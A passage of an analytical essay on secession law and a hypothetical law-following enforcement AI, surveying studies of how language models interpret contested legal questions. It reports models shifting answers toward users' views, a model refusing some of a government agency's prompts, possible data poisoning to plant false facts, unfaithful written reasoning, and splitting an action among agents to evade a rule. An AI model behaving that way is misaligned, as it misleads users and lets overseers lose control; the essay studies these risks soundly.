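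The Privy Council, the London court that heard final appeals from British colonies, took the case anyway. It decided *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke* in July 1968 (reported in 1969). The judges held, by four to one, that Smith's government was not lawful for any purpose and that the detention was invalid. Lord Reid reasoned that the British Parliament was still sovereign over the colony and had removed the colony's power to legislate. He concluded that judges could not use necessity to get around an order that Parliament had authorised.

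Lord Reid accepted success as a test where the new rulers had no rival, and so accepted the results in Pakistan and Uganda. But in Rhodesia, Britain was still trying to regain control, and it was "impossible to predict with certainty" whether it would. He argued that a usurper could not be the lawful ruler during such a contest, because otherwise the ousted government would be opposing the lawful ruler merely by asserting its own rights.

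Lord Pearce, who dissented, agreed that the regime was unlawful but accepted the necessity argument within limits much like Fieldsend's. Britain had taken the power to make laws for the colony's good government but had never used it. He thought ignoring all the regime's laws would leave Rhodesians with no way to meet ordinary needs.

The ruling did not free Madzimbamuto. *Rhodesian Judges In A Dilemma* (The Press, 1968) reported that the High Court suspended all criminal proceedings until it had ruled in a trial of 32 Africans in which the Privy Council's decision had come up. Later that year, in *R v. Ndhlovu*, Rhodesia's appeal judges held that the Privy Council's decision did not bind them. Beadle was now reasonably certain that Britain would not remove the regime in the foreseeable future, so he regarded the regime's constitution as the only valid one. His court had begun the case under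 one constitution and now claimed to sit under another. According to Hansard (1968), a British minister told Parliament in October that the Privy Council's judgments bound Rhodesia's courts but that those courts disputed this.

In *The Privy Council and the Gentle Revolution*, Hahlo defends the Rhodesian judges. He argues that courts in the breakaway territory, the parent state and a neutral country can each correctly give a different answer. He says a judge who stays in office in the territory must apply the law in force there, and one who can't accept it should resign. As an example from a neutral country, he cites a West German case in which Britain tried to seize banknotes that a German firm had printed for Rhodesia. By his account, the German court gave effect to measures necessary for normal administration.

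Hahlo is persuasive about marriages and burglaries, where treating everything as void would punish ordinary people, but less so about detention without trial, which helped keep the regime in power. His argument also assumes that the judges were only describing the regime's control. Their work was part of that control, because prison officers and police could point to a court that had sat since before independence and still upheld their orders.

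Beadle answered that judges only declare the law and leave its enforcement to the administration, so they do not take part in the struggle for power. That argument does not apply to an enforcement AI, because it is part of the administration.

His prediction held for about eleven years. Sanctions and a guerrilla war weakened the regime, a British governor took charge in December 1979, and the country became independent as Zimbabwe in April 1980, with Fieldsend as its first chief justice. A court asking whether Smith's government had succeeded would have reached different answers in 1966, 1970 and 1980, even though the events of November 1965 were the same.

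### Later success and earlier rights

The Supreme Court of Canada avoided much of this difficulty in its 1998 opinion by considering separately whether a break with the constitution succeeds and whether it is lawful, which *Dosso* had treated as one question. The court accepted that Quebec might declare independence unconstitutionally and still succeed in fact. Success would ultimately depend on recognition by other states, but recognition would not provide "any retroactive justification" for the secession under either Canadian or international law.

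The judges compared effectivity to squatting. A squatter may eventually become the owner of land if the true owner does nothing for long enough, but that does not mean the squatter had a right to move in. Similarly, a province that kept control for decades might become a state without ever having had a right to secede. In *Dosso*, by contrast, the chief justice held that whether a revolution is itself legal depends on whether it succeeds.

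The Canadian approach is more useful to an AI that must act during a dispute. The standing rule protects a member that is "lawfully withdrawing", which most naturally refers to the law in force while the member is leaving. On that reading, the AI does not have to predict whether M will win. But the law in force at the start is usually U's, so M will lose unless U's constitution or some outside law lets it leave. It is also unclear when an AI should stop treating a territory as part of the union. Beadle's judges moved too early, but in November 1972 the British government still insisted that there was "no lawful Government of Southern Rhodesia" (Hansard 1972). The minister added that Britain had not assumed the government of the territory either.

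### An enforcer that judges success

Suppose the drafters of the standing rule had adopted something like Beadle's test, under which M's exit counts as lawful if M's government will probably keep control. The AI would then have to predict whether M will succeed while deciding whether to freeze the money M uses to pay its police, judges and teachers.

Suppose M has a 70% chance of keeping control if the AI leaves M's accounts alone and a 20% chance if the AI freezes them. An AI that intends to freeze the accounts will expect M to fail and conclude that the freeze is allowed, while one that intends to hold back will expect M to succeed and conclude that a freeze is forbidden. Both predictions are accurate, and the test gives no reason to prefer either. Better forecasting would not help, because the outcome depends on the decision that the forecast is supposed to guide.

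Coercion can also strengthen a secession. After Lincoln called for troops in April 1861, four more states joined the seven that had already seceded. If a freeze rallied M's people and raised M's chance of success from 40% to 60%, the AI could not act consistently, because it would judge the freeze forbidden if it intended to go ahead and allowed if it intended to hold back.

Lord Reid held that a breakaway government cannot be lawful while the old government is still trying to regain control. Freezing M's accounts is an attempt to regain control, so each freeze would help keep M's government unlawful, which would then justify the next freeze. Human governments eventually give up such contests because blockades and garrisons are expensive and kill people. An automated system could renew a freeze every morning for decades at almost no cost, so U might never give up its claim.

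Human judges face a weaker version of this. Goldin, one of the first two judges in Madzimbamuto's case, thought it "completely unrealistic" to suppose that a ruling could change who governed Rhodesia. He may have been right, since a court depends on other people to carry out its orders. An enforcement AI that controls every bank account in M depends on them far less.

The AI could try to estimate how firmly M would be in control if the AI did nothing. That would remove the loop in the first example, but U could still get the finding it wanted by having its human officials cut off M's money before asking the AI to judge. If lawfulness depended on M's success, U's government would therefore have a reason to coerce M before seeking a judgment.

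## How well can AI systems judge a contested legal question?

A language model might interpret a constitution well but predict poorly how a court will interpret it. It might also do both well and still change its answer when someone rewords the question. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and on disputes much less contentious than M's.

### Reading legal texts

The AI's standing rule is short and vague, and models often disagree about rules of that kind. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Five open models judged whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule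 that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share was over 85%. Only one of the five models had to dissent for a conversation to count as a disagreement, and these rules are vaguer than most statutes, but the phrase "a lawfully withdrawing member" is not much clearer.

He and colleagues then took the five rules that had caused the most disagreement and gave the models twelve instructions for reading them, based on principles that American judges use. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all five models agree and rises as their verdicts split more evenly. Average entropy was highest, or close to highest, when the models had no instruction. U could therefore probably make its AI more predictable by specifying how to read the standing rule, but that would not make the AI's reading correct. An instruction to read the rule narrowly might make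 every model agree only because it led them all to decide against M. Without instructions, all five models tended to read rules broadly, which might favour M.

American judges have asked chatbots what legal words mean. In an insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), this approach assumes there is one correct answer, and a more capable model would not help if there is none.

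A chatbot can also set out the competing readings. In *Legal interpretation and AI*, Janeček and Sartor (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 whether Hart's rule against vehicles in the park covers bicycles. It answered "Often yes, but not always", depending on whether the rule was meant to protect pedestrians, protect the grass or reduce noise. That is a good answer for a lawyer preparing a case, but an enforcement AI would still have to decide whether to freeze M's accounts.

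In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, while GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and was not affected by sympathy, much like students who had taken part. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

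GPT-4o is now several generations old, but somewhat newer models behaved similarly. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice, whereas the humans balanced the two. The word "lawfully" in the standing rule would presumably lead an AI to follow the law and largely ignore justice. That could matter in an exit dispute, because some of the most important rulings, such as the Canadian opinion of 1998, went beyond the constitution's text.

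In a lecture in April 2026, Posner described a later experiment that used a complex problem about which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, human judges gave inconsistent answers and made occasional errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. A judge in an ordinary case of this kind can rely on one legal system's rules for choosing between laws. M's problem seems similar, but M's court and U's court may share no such rules.

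Models can also differ sharply from one another. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal if the other party could be fully compensated. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The gap may partly reflect different views of business ethics, because the question was about what to do and not only about what the law requires. Even so, a government that could choose among systems this different might largely determine the verdict by its choice of system.

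### Predicting what a court will decide

A model's judgment of what the law requires may differ from its prediction of what a court will decide. Katz and Zamir found that models were somewhat less rigid when asked to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own. The ability to predict a court's decision does not settle whether an enforcement AI should act on that prediction.

Researchers who test prediction need judgments that the models have not already read, so *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) uses 30 cases from the European Court of Human Rights published from April 2025 onwards. A sample this small gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a model predicted 21 of the 30 results correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 50% to 85%.

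Results may also depend on who is judging. *The Judge Variable* (2025) trained models on the past decisions of individual judges and compared them with a model trained on similar cases from many judges. This method needs a long record for each judge, but hardly any judge has decided more than a few secession cases. Individual judges matter in such disputes, since the courts split over both the Catalan amnesty and Texas's right to sue.

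Accuracy is also harder to measure for a ruling on secession than for a prison sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. The study measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence. That benchmark is reasonable for prison terms, but a ruling that M's exit is valid can't be averaged with one that it is void.

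The appeal over Alberta's independence petition, still undecided in late October 2026, offers a fair test. Before the judges rule, a researcher could ask several models to forecast the outcome and give reasons. One case would show little about accuracy, but the reasons might show whether the models took into account that the appeal depends largely on a transitional rule and the duty to consult First Nations, rather than on whether Alberta may secede.

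### The same question in different words

Katz and Zamir found much less random variation in the models' decisions than in the humans'. This consistency does not guarantee that a model will give the same answer when a question is reworded. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested this by asking about each of 138 items, based on real insurance contracts, in nine different ways. It concluded that large-scale training on text is not enough to prepare models to judge the ordinary meaning of legal words.

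Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues asked nine models about 24 political issues, phrasing each question three ways (*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, 2026). Every model switched sides between phrasings on at least one issue. Mistral-7B, a small model, switched on 11, while GPT-5 switched only on the dispute between India and Pakistan over Kashmir.

Short arguments had more effect on GPT-5. Its answer changed on three issues when the prompt included a brief argument for the other side, and on four when it included arguments for both sides. A judge should respond to a good argument, but these were single sentences with no evidence. In M's case, the AI's decision might depend on whether U's order included a sentence of justification.

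The order in which a model receives information may also affect its judgment. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), language models played jurors in controversial criminal cases. Their early impressions tended to persist, and their decisions followed ideology or affinity with the defendant. In *Judge AI*, by contrast, sympathy did not sway GPT-4o. One likely reason for the difference is that the simulated jurors had personal profiles, whereas Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o for a judge's decision. An enforcement AI that read U's account of the exit first might form a similarly persistent impression of M.

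### Disputed territory and statehood

Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models could assign the same disputed territory to different countries depending on the language of the question, and some newer models still do. Alali and colleagues tested models on seven issues between countries with different languages, and the models' answers reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. For example, GPT-4o-mini's answers on the Aegean islands dispute favoured Greece when the question was in Greek and Turkey when it was in Turkish.

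The models were much steadier on Crimea than on Kashmir. Seven of the nine never changed their answer on Crimea under any of the methods Alali and colleagues tried, whereas eight of the nine changed theirs at least once on Kashmir. This may reflect the state of the law, since the UN General Assembly has rejected Russia's claim to Crimea while governments still dispute Kashmir's status. It may also just reflect how often the models' training text repeats one answer. The prompts often made the models choose between two countries, so the results are poor evidence of whether a model would recognise that a question is unsettled.

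*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested more recent models on the war in Ukraine. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements, including several about Crimea, in 112 languages. Each model rated each statement ten times per language, for a total of 67,200 ratings. Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a score from −100 to 100, where negative scores mean more agreement with the Ukrainian side. The average score was about −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

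The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. They tended to lean less towards Ukraine in the official languages of countries that had supported it less in UN votes (a correlation of 0.38). Among 41 donor countries, the correlation with aid to Ukraine was stronger, at 0.71.

Translation may explain some of this. Chupilkin relied on automatic translations, and a model that understands Sango poorly might give answers nearer the middle without having absorbed any Russian argument. That is a weaker explanation for the 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian, since the models presumably read both languages well.

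Other studies found that language had less effect. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), switching from English to French, Russian or Chinese seldom changed a model's position. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025), a Korean model consistently favoured Korea's position whatever the language of the question, including on the islands that Korea calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima. A developer's location may sometimes affect a model's answers more than the user's language does.

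A user's politics can also affect the answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six AI systems on five topics, including Catalan independence. In 1,800 of the 7,500 conversations, a scripted user asked about Catalonia and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Most of these users had first revealed a view, from strongly unionist to strongly pro-independence. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash usually took a position and shifted it towards the user's. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to take a position in 96% of its answers, regardless of the user's politics, and Grok 4.3 leaned unionist with every user.

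Timoneda studied political opinions, and a model might defer less to its user on what Spanish law permits. The finding is still relevant to M's case, because the AI can tell from an order to freeze M's accounts which side its user is on.

### Why good results may not carry over

A model that correctly explained every leading secession case might only be repeating what it had read, since thousands of articles discuss the judgments on Texas, Quebec and Kosovo. To test whether a model can reason about secession, researchers need disputes it has not seen. Courts decide very few secession cases, whereas a benchmark on insurance can draw on hundreds of contracts.

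Each of those judgments also belongs to its own legal system. A model that learned from American, Canadian and Spanish cases that a region may not secede on its own authority would be wrong about Nevis. A model could also make the opposite mistake by treating the Kosovo opinion as a general permission to secede.

There is also no answer key that both sides would accept. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's legislature, put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in Chinese and English. He passed an answer only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoided certain phrases, such as "One China principle", so a model could lose a point for accurately describing Beijing's position. GPT-5.2 got full marks in both languages and Qwen3 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, got none in either, but a key written in Beijing would probably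 reverse that ranking.

Ko reports language bias in 15 of the models, but his table shows different scores in Chinese and English for only 12. By his statistical test, the gap was significant only for DeepSeek Chat, which passed five questions in Chinese and one in English.

Timoneda's scoring raises the same problem less obviously. It counted an answer that Catalonia's future should be resolved "within the constitutional framework" as leaning unionist. That is fair as a measure of political leaning, because Spain's constitution favours the unionist side, but the answer is also close to what the Constitutional Court held. A test of legal judgment that used this scoring would therefore mark a model as biased for correctly reporting Spanish law.

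Interested parties can also influence a model's training data. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes a panel where a speaker cited research by Google computer scientists suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model's output for as little as $60, by buying expired web domains or editing Wikipedia. States can spend far more, and Chupilkin cites evidence that material coordinated by the Chinese state appears in training data and that further training on it can change a model's answers, although he did not trace the differences he found to any particular source.

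M and U would both have reason to try this, and either government could do it without lying, by publishing hundreds of accurate legal commentaries that all supported its side. An insurance company has much less to gain from changing how models interpret "landscaping".

### A test that swaps the parties

Contested legal questions have no agreed correct answer, so researchers could test whether a model gives the same answer when only irrelevant details change. They would write one case file containing the facts of a secession, the relevant constitutions and the rulings of both courts. They would then ask the model to say, using only the law in the file, whether the secession was lawful, unlawful or unsettled, and under which law.

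Versions of the file would differ in up to three ways. The parties might be called M and U, Catalonia and Spain, Kosovo and Serbia, or Crimea and Ukraine. The file might be in English, Spanish or Russian. The request might come from the member's government, the union's government or an outside court. Running each of the 36 resulting versions 20 times would produce 720 answers for each model.

Suppose a model found the exit unlawful in 70% of its answers to the union's government and 40% of its answers to the member's government. The law and the facts would be the same, so the 30-point gap would be due to who was asking. Lawyers would have to check the translations, because a small change in a phrase like "a majority of its people" could justify a different answer.

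A model that always answered "unsettled" would pass this test without judging anything, so the researchers would also need versions in which the answer should change. For example, they could use Nevis's two-thirds rule and raise the vote for leaving from 61.7% to 68%. A good model would change its answer when the vote crossed the threshold and keep it when the researchers replaced Catalonia with Crimea. These results would still not prove that its answers were correct, since a model can be consistently wrong.

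No published study appears to have made all three swaps in an exit dispute, though several have made one or two of them elsewhere. Chupilkin changed only the language, as did *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) in a simulated geopolitical dispute. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* swapped both country labels and languages, but studied historical events. *Same question, different history* (2026) used twelve languages to cover 21 disputes over which nation's claimant deserved credit, and varied whether the question named a rival.

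Timoneda varied the user's politics, but in one language and without legal materials. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) may come closest to changing the commissioning authority. In that study, models summarised Swiss court cases for a judge, a prosecutor or a defence lawyer, among other roles, and evaluators checked whom the summaries favoured. A full test would need 720 answers, about 1% of the number Chupilkin collected, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle.

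## Whose interpretation should the AI follow?

Even if an AI gave the same answer however anyone worded the question, it would still face two courts that disagree about M. It could act on its own reading of the law or defer to another body's. The standing rule doesn't specify an interpreter, so whoever chooses one will largely decide whether the AI freezes M's accounts.

### Why build an AI that refuses illegal orders?

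Governments obey the law partly because the people who work for them can refuse to break it, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out in their proposal for law-following AI. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders. A president who wanted to become a dictator would need many soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and some might refuse. Officials also have reason to fear prosecution, but a court cannot imprison an AI.

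O'Keefe and colleagues call an AI that is merely loyal an "AI henchman". They compare it to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who obeys the law only when breaking it would do him more harm than good. The henchman would consider only the harm to its employer, and if that employer is a government, legal immunities often protect it from lawsuits. They therefore propose that the law require AI agents to refuse illegal orders and illegal methods, at least in high-stakes work such as government. The agents would not have to follow every law, but core constitutional and criminal law would take priority, because it matters much more that an AI refrains from murder than from jaywalking.

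The proposal is most convincing where nobody disputes what the law requires. In one of its examples, a prisoner will suffer permanent damage to their eyesight without a daily dose of medicine. The US Constitution forbids prison officials to withhold treatment out of deliberate indifference to a serious medical need, so a law-following AI would provide the medicine even if its superiors wanted to punish the prisoner. Secession is also a matter of core constitutional law, but the AI may not know which order is illegal.

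Critics at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025 also compared law-following AI to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they support the law in question, as with traffic rules (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). Automation could also mean that rules are applied more strictly than legislators ever expected. If M published its referendum notice a day late, human officials would probably overlook it, but a very strict AI might conclude that M was not leaving lawfully. Under the original proposal, law-following AIs should probably not obey every law perfectly, partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop. This concession matters in a dispute about secession, since many present-day states began with an act that the old constitution forbade.

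### Judging the law or predicting the court

A law-following AI needs a way to decide whether an action is illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that if it relies on its own judgement, it might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and threaten the stability of the legal order by acting on them. A law professor with an eccentric theory of secession can publish an article about it, but an enforcement AI with the same theory could cut off a region's money.

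They find it more appealing for the AI to predict how a court would probably decide, because this ties its decisions to people with recognised authority. But many rules that bind a government are unlikely to come before a court. Suppose U's law let nobody challenge a freeze that ministers ordered on security grounds. An AI that only predicted court rulings might expect no court to object, and so treat every such freeze as lawful, much as Holmes's bad man would.

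Prediction also needs limits on what the AI may take into account. O'Keefe and colleagues would not let it consider its ability to bribe a judge, hide evidence or persuade the president to issue a pardon. They compare its task to that of US federal judges who must apply state law that the state's own courts have not settled. These judges estimate how the state's highest court would rule, but they should not base the estimate on a belief that one of its members takes bribes.

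These limits bring prediction closer to the AI's own judgement. Suppose the AI expects U's judges to uphold the freeze because U's government has threatened to cut their pay. It should presumably ignore the threat and predict how the judges would rule without it. It might then have to set aside their party loyalties and their fear of riots too. The more of these influences it excludes, the closer it comes to asking what the law requires. Published judgments don't help much in excluding them, because judges often deliberately leave out part of the reasoning that led to their decision, as participants at the Cambridge workshop noted.

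### Six possible interpreters

The AI could follow the government that deploys it, either side's court, a prediction that combines several courts, its own reading, or an outside tribunal. The ratings below are rough judgements about M's case.

| Interpreter | Legitimacy | Independence from M and U | Speed | Resistance to capture | Result for M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U's government | Elected, but judging its own order | None | Immediate | Low | The freeze goes ahead |
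| U's apex court | High in U, disputed in M | Partial | Has already ruled | Fair | The standing rule gives no protection |
| M's court | High in M, disputed in U | Partial | Has already ruled | Fair | The AI refuses to freeze |
| Prediction across courts | Borrowed from the courts | Depends on their weights | Immediate | Depends on who sets the weights | Depends on the weights |
| The AI's own reading | Low | Depends on who built and instructed it | Immediate | Low | Hard to predict |
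| International court or agreed tribunal | High if both sides accepted it beforehand | High | Weeks to years | Fair to high | No ruling to follow yet |

### The government that gives the order

The best argument for following U's government is that voters elected it and can remove it. It can also answer immediately and give every agency the same answer. If the AI that runs U's banks and the AI that runs its borders followed different interpretations, one might treat M as a foreign country while the other still treated it as a member. Where no court will ever review a rule, the government's own lawyers may be the only people who interpret it.

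Under American law, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the whole executive branch, though in practice the attorney general and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel usually do so. O'Keefe and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether a statute requiring executive agencies to use law-following AIs would unconstitutionally intrude on that authority if the AIs sometimes refused to accept the president's interpretation.

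For M, however, deferring to U's government would make the standing rule ineffective. Whenever ministers ordered the freeze, they would also be deciding that M was not leaving lawfully, so the AI could never have a reason to refuse. The drafters almost certainly did not intend a restriction that the restricted party could lift whenever it mattered.

A weaker form of deference would require the government's chief lawyer to publish a reasoned opinion before the AI acted. This could help, because government lawyers do sometimes tell their clients what they may not do, as Jeremiah Black did with President Buchanan in 1860, and a written opinion would give a court something to review. But Black's opinion restrained Buchanan only because Buchanan accepted it, and a president who wanted a different answer could have appointed a different attorney general.

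### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, fought publicly over a contract term that allowed every "lawful" use without saying who would decide what was lawful. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a largely undisputed account of the facts. In autumn 2025, during discussions about using Claude on a military platform, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

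The department would in practice have decided what was lawful, because it gave the models their instructions. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used the models, and its restrictions were contractual, with no technical enforcement. If an enforcement AI were allowed to carry out "all lawful orders", U's government would likewise decide in practice which orders were lawful, unless the AI or a court were responsible for checking them.

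Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. These were the company's main objections, rather than a concern that the department would misread the law. The surveillance objection points to a limit of law-following AI, which restrains a government only as far as the law does. If a U statute let ministers freeze any member's money for any reason, an AI that only followed the law would freeze M's.

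The government's argument was about democratic control. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, who wrote that control of the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". This is a serious point because voters can remove a president but not a software company's directors. But it is a better argument for letting the department change suppliers than for punishing the company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

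On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the head of the defence department, designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers, but held that these measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism and that the designation violated the governing statute. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that she gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

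Four weeks later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation of Anthropic under a different statute. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The majority found that Hegseth had not exceeded his powers under that statute or the constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

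These rulings show that an instruction to "follow the courts" can be incomplete even within one legal system. A purchasing AI told to exclude companies that the government had lawfully designated would have found that one federal court had ruled for Anthropic and another against it on closely related facts, and that neither court had to follow the other. The rulings were about the government's treatment of a supplier, so they do not settle who decides what a "lawful" use is.

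### U's apex court

The conventional choice for an AI that belongs to U's government would be to defer to U's highest court. Courts exist to resolve legal disputes, including disputes with governments, and American lawyers widely accept that judges have the last word on what the law is. A minority, known as departmentalists, hold that each branch of government may interpret the constitution for itself. U's court also publishes its reasons, so the AI can check exactly what the judges decided.

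M replies that the court belongs to one of the parties. U's constitution created it, U's institutions appoint its judges, and the parties may be disputing whether that constitution still governs M. This objection is strongest when the court rules for U. Judges' independence is much easier to believe when they rule against the government that appointed them, as when the UK Supreme Court stopped ministers from giving notice under Article 50 on their own authority. If U's court had held that M was leaving lawfully, U's AI would have had almost no excuse for freezing the accounts. But the court has held the exit void, so deferring to it removes the protection of the standing rule, though the freeze would still need its own legal basis.

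Automation would also make individual judges far more powerful. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine that a single trial judge could change how every law-following AI interprets the law. A mistaken ruling usually spreads unevenly among human officials, and some people delay or appeal before acting on it, but thousands of AIs might all apply it within minutes. Even honest judges' personal theories would have much larger effects, and anyone who wanted to influence the AIs would have more reason to pressure judges.

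As a remedy, they suggest that a panel of trial judges, drawn at random from around the country, be the first to hear disputes about the law governing these AIs. Congress already sends some election cases to three-judge panels, because such cases need an unusual degree of public acceptance. Random selection would make it harder for a government to choose a sympathetic judge or know in advance whom to pressure.

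A panel also reduces the influence of unusual views. Suppose 20% of U's judges hold an unusual theory of secession. A judge drawn at random would hold it 20% of the time, but it would have a majority on a random panel of three only about 10% of the time. However, a panel slightly increases the effect of a bias that most judges share. If 60% of U's judges lean towards U, the chance of a decision for U rises from 60% with one judge to about 65% with three. The panel might also include no judges from M. If 20 of U's 200 judges came from M, about 73% of random panels would include none of them.

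### M's court

The best case for following M's court is that the standing rule exists to protect members, and it would protect them little if the stronger party's judges alone decided when it applies. M's court also knows M's constitution best, and M's residents are the people who would lose access to their wages and pensions. St Kitts and Nevis already trusts the departing side in a similar way, by letting an officer of the Nevis assembly certify that a secession meets the conditions.

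That arrangement works because the constitution fixes the test in advance and the official only confirms that it has been met. M's court would be interpreting the test. If its reading bound U's AI, any member could exempt itself from coercion by getting a favourable judgment from judges its government might have just appointed. A union of ten members would also have ten final interpreters of the same rule, and two of them might disagree about a border or a shared debt.

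Following M's court would lead the AI to refuse the freeze. Like U's court, M's court is most persuasive when it rules against its own side. If it had ruled that M's vote did not meet the requirements of M's own constitution, U's AI could safely have relied on that ruling, since nobody would suspect the judges of favouring U.

### A prediction across several courts

The AI could estimate how several courts would rule and combine the answers, rather than choose a single court. This would take more legal opinion into account than any single ruling does, and it could reveal points on which the courts agree. For example, M's court and U's court might both hold that nobody may freeze a hospital's account, even if they disagree about everything else.

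The result on the main question depends on how much weight the AI gives each court. The AI scores U's court 0 because it says the exit is invalid, and M's court 1 because it says the exit is valid. Suppose the AI also estimates a 40% chance that a neutral court would find the exit valid.

- With equal weights, the combined score is 47%.
- If U's court counts double, the score falls to 35%.
- If M's court counts double, it rises to 60%.

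Whoever sets the weights can therefore put M above or below 50% without changing any prediction. No legal source supplies the weights, and any argument for giving U's court more weight is an argument about whose constitution governs M.

The combined score of 47% also averages two known rulings with a guess about a third court that nobody has asked, so it isn't the probability of a single event. The three courts might be answering different questions, as the courts that dealt with Catalonia did. An AI would do better to report each answer separately, with the law that the court applied.

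### The AI's own reading

The AI can produce its own reading in seconds, and neither M nor U may control that reading. It can also examine every relevant judgment, which no human official could do in the time available. If both courts had plainly misquoted the founding treaty, it would seem perverse to forbid the AI to notice the error.

However, its independence depends on who designed it. In a workshop report, O'Keefe and his colleagues ask whether a law-following AI should be a textualist, who keeps closely to a law's words, or a purposivist, who gives more weight to its aims. A textualist AI might hold that M, having only voted, is not yet "withdrawing", while a purposivist one might protect M anyway. The developer, or U's government as the customer, would have settled much of the case when it chose between these methods, perhaps years before M voted.

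Developers already write rules that partly determine their models' legal behaviour. Maas and Olasunkanmi's *Treaty-Following AI* notes that developers have drawn principles for their models from sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The rules can vary by customer. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the US military had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations. If a developer wrote U's standing rule, U's government could likewise try to negotiate its removal before the next referendum.

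It also matters whether a developer puts a rule in a contract or builds it into the model. Anthropic's two restrictions on military use were contract terms, which could not stop the model from doing anything. But when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, the model refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. A standing rule that existed only in U's contract would depend on someone noticing a breach after the freeze. A rule built into the model could prevent the freeze, but it might also block lawful orders that looked similar.

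It is also hard to check whether an AI is applying the law in good faith or rationalising a conclusion it reached for other reasons. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that many legal questions are easier to resolve with a convenient false premise. They also describe a more pragmatic view, that treaty partners could test an AI on many cases until they were satisfied with its answers, much as people judge human judges by their consistency because nobody can read their minds. Such testing would work better for routine treaty questions than for M's exit, since M and U would disagree about which answers were satisfactory.

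Dividing the work among several AIs could also get around the standing rule. One agent might list M's accounts, a second mark them for review, and a third block payments from every marked account. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that each agent could find its own step lawful even if the overall result was unlawful. The rule would therefore have to apply to the whole operation, and at least one agent would need to know what the others were doing.

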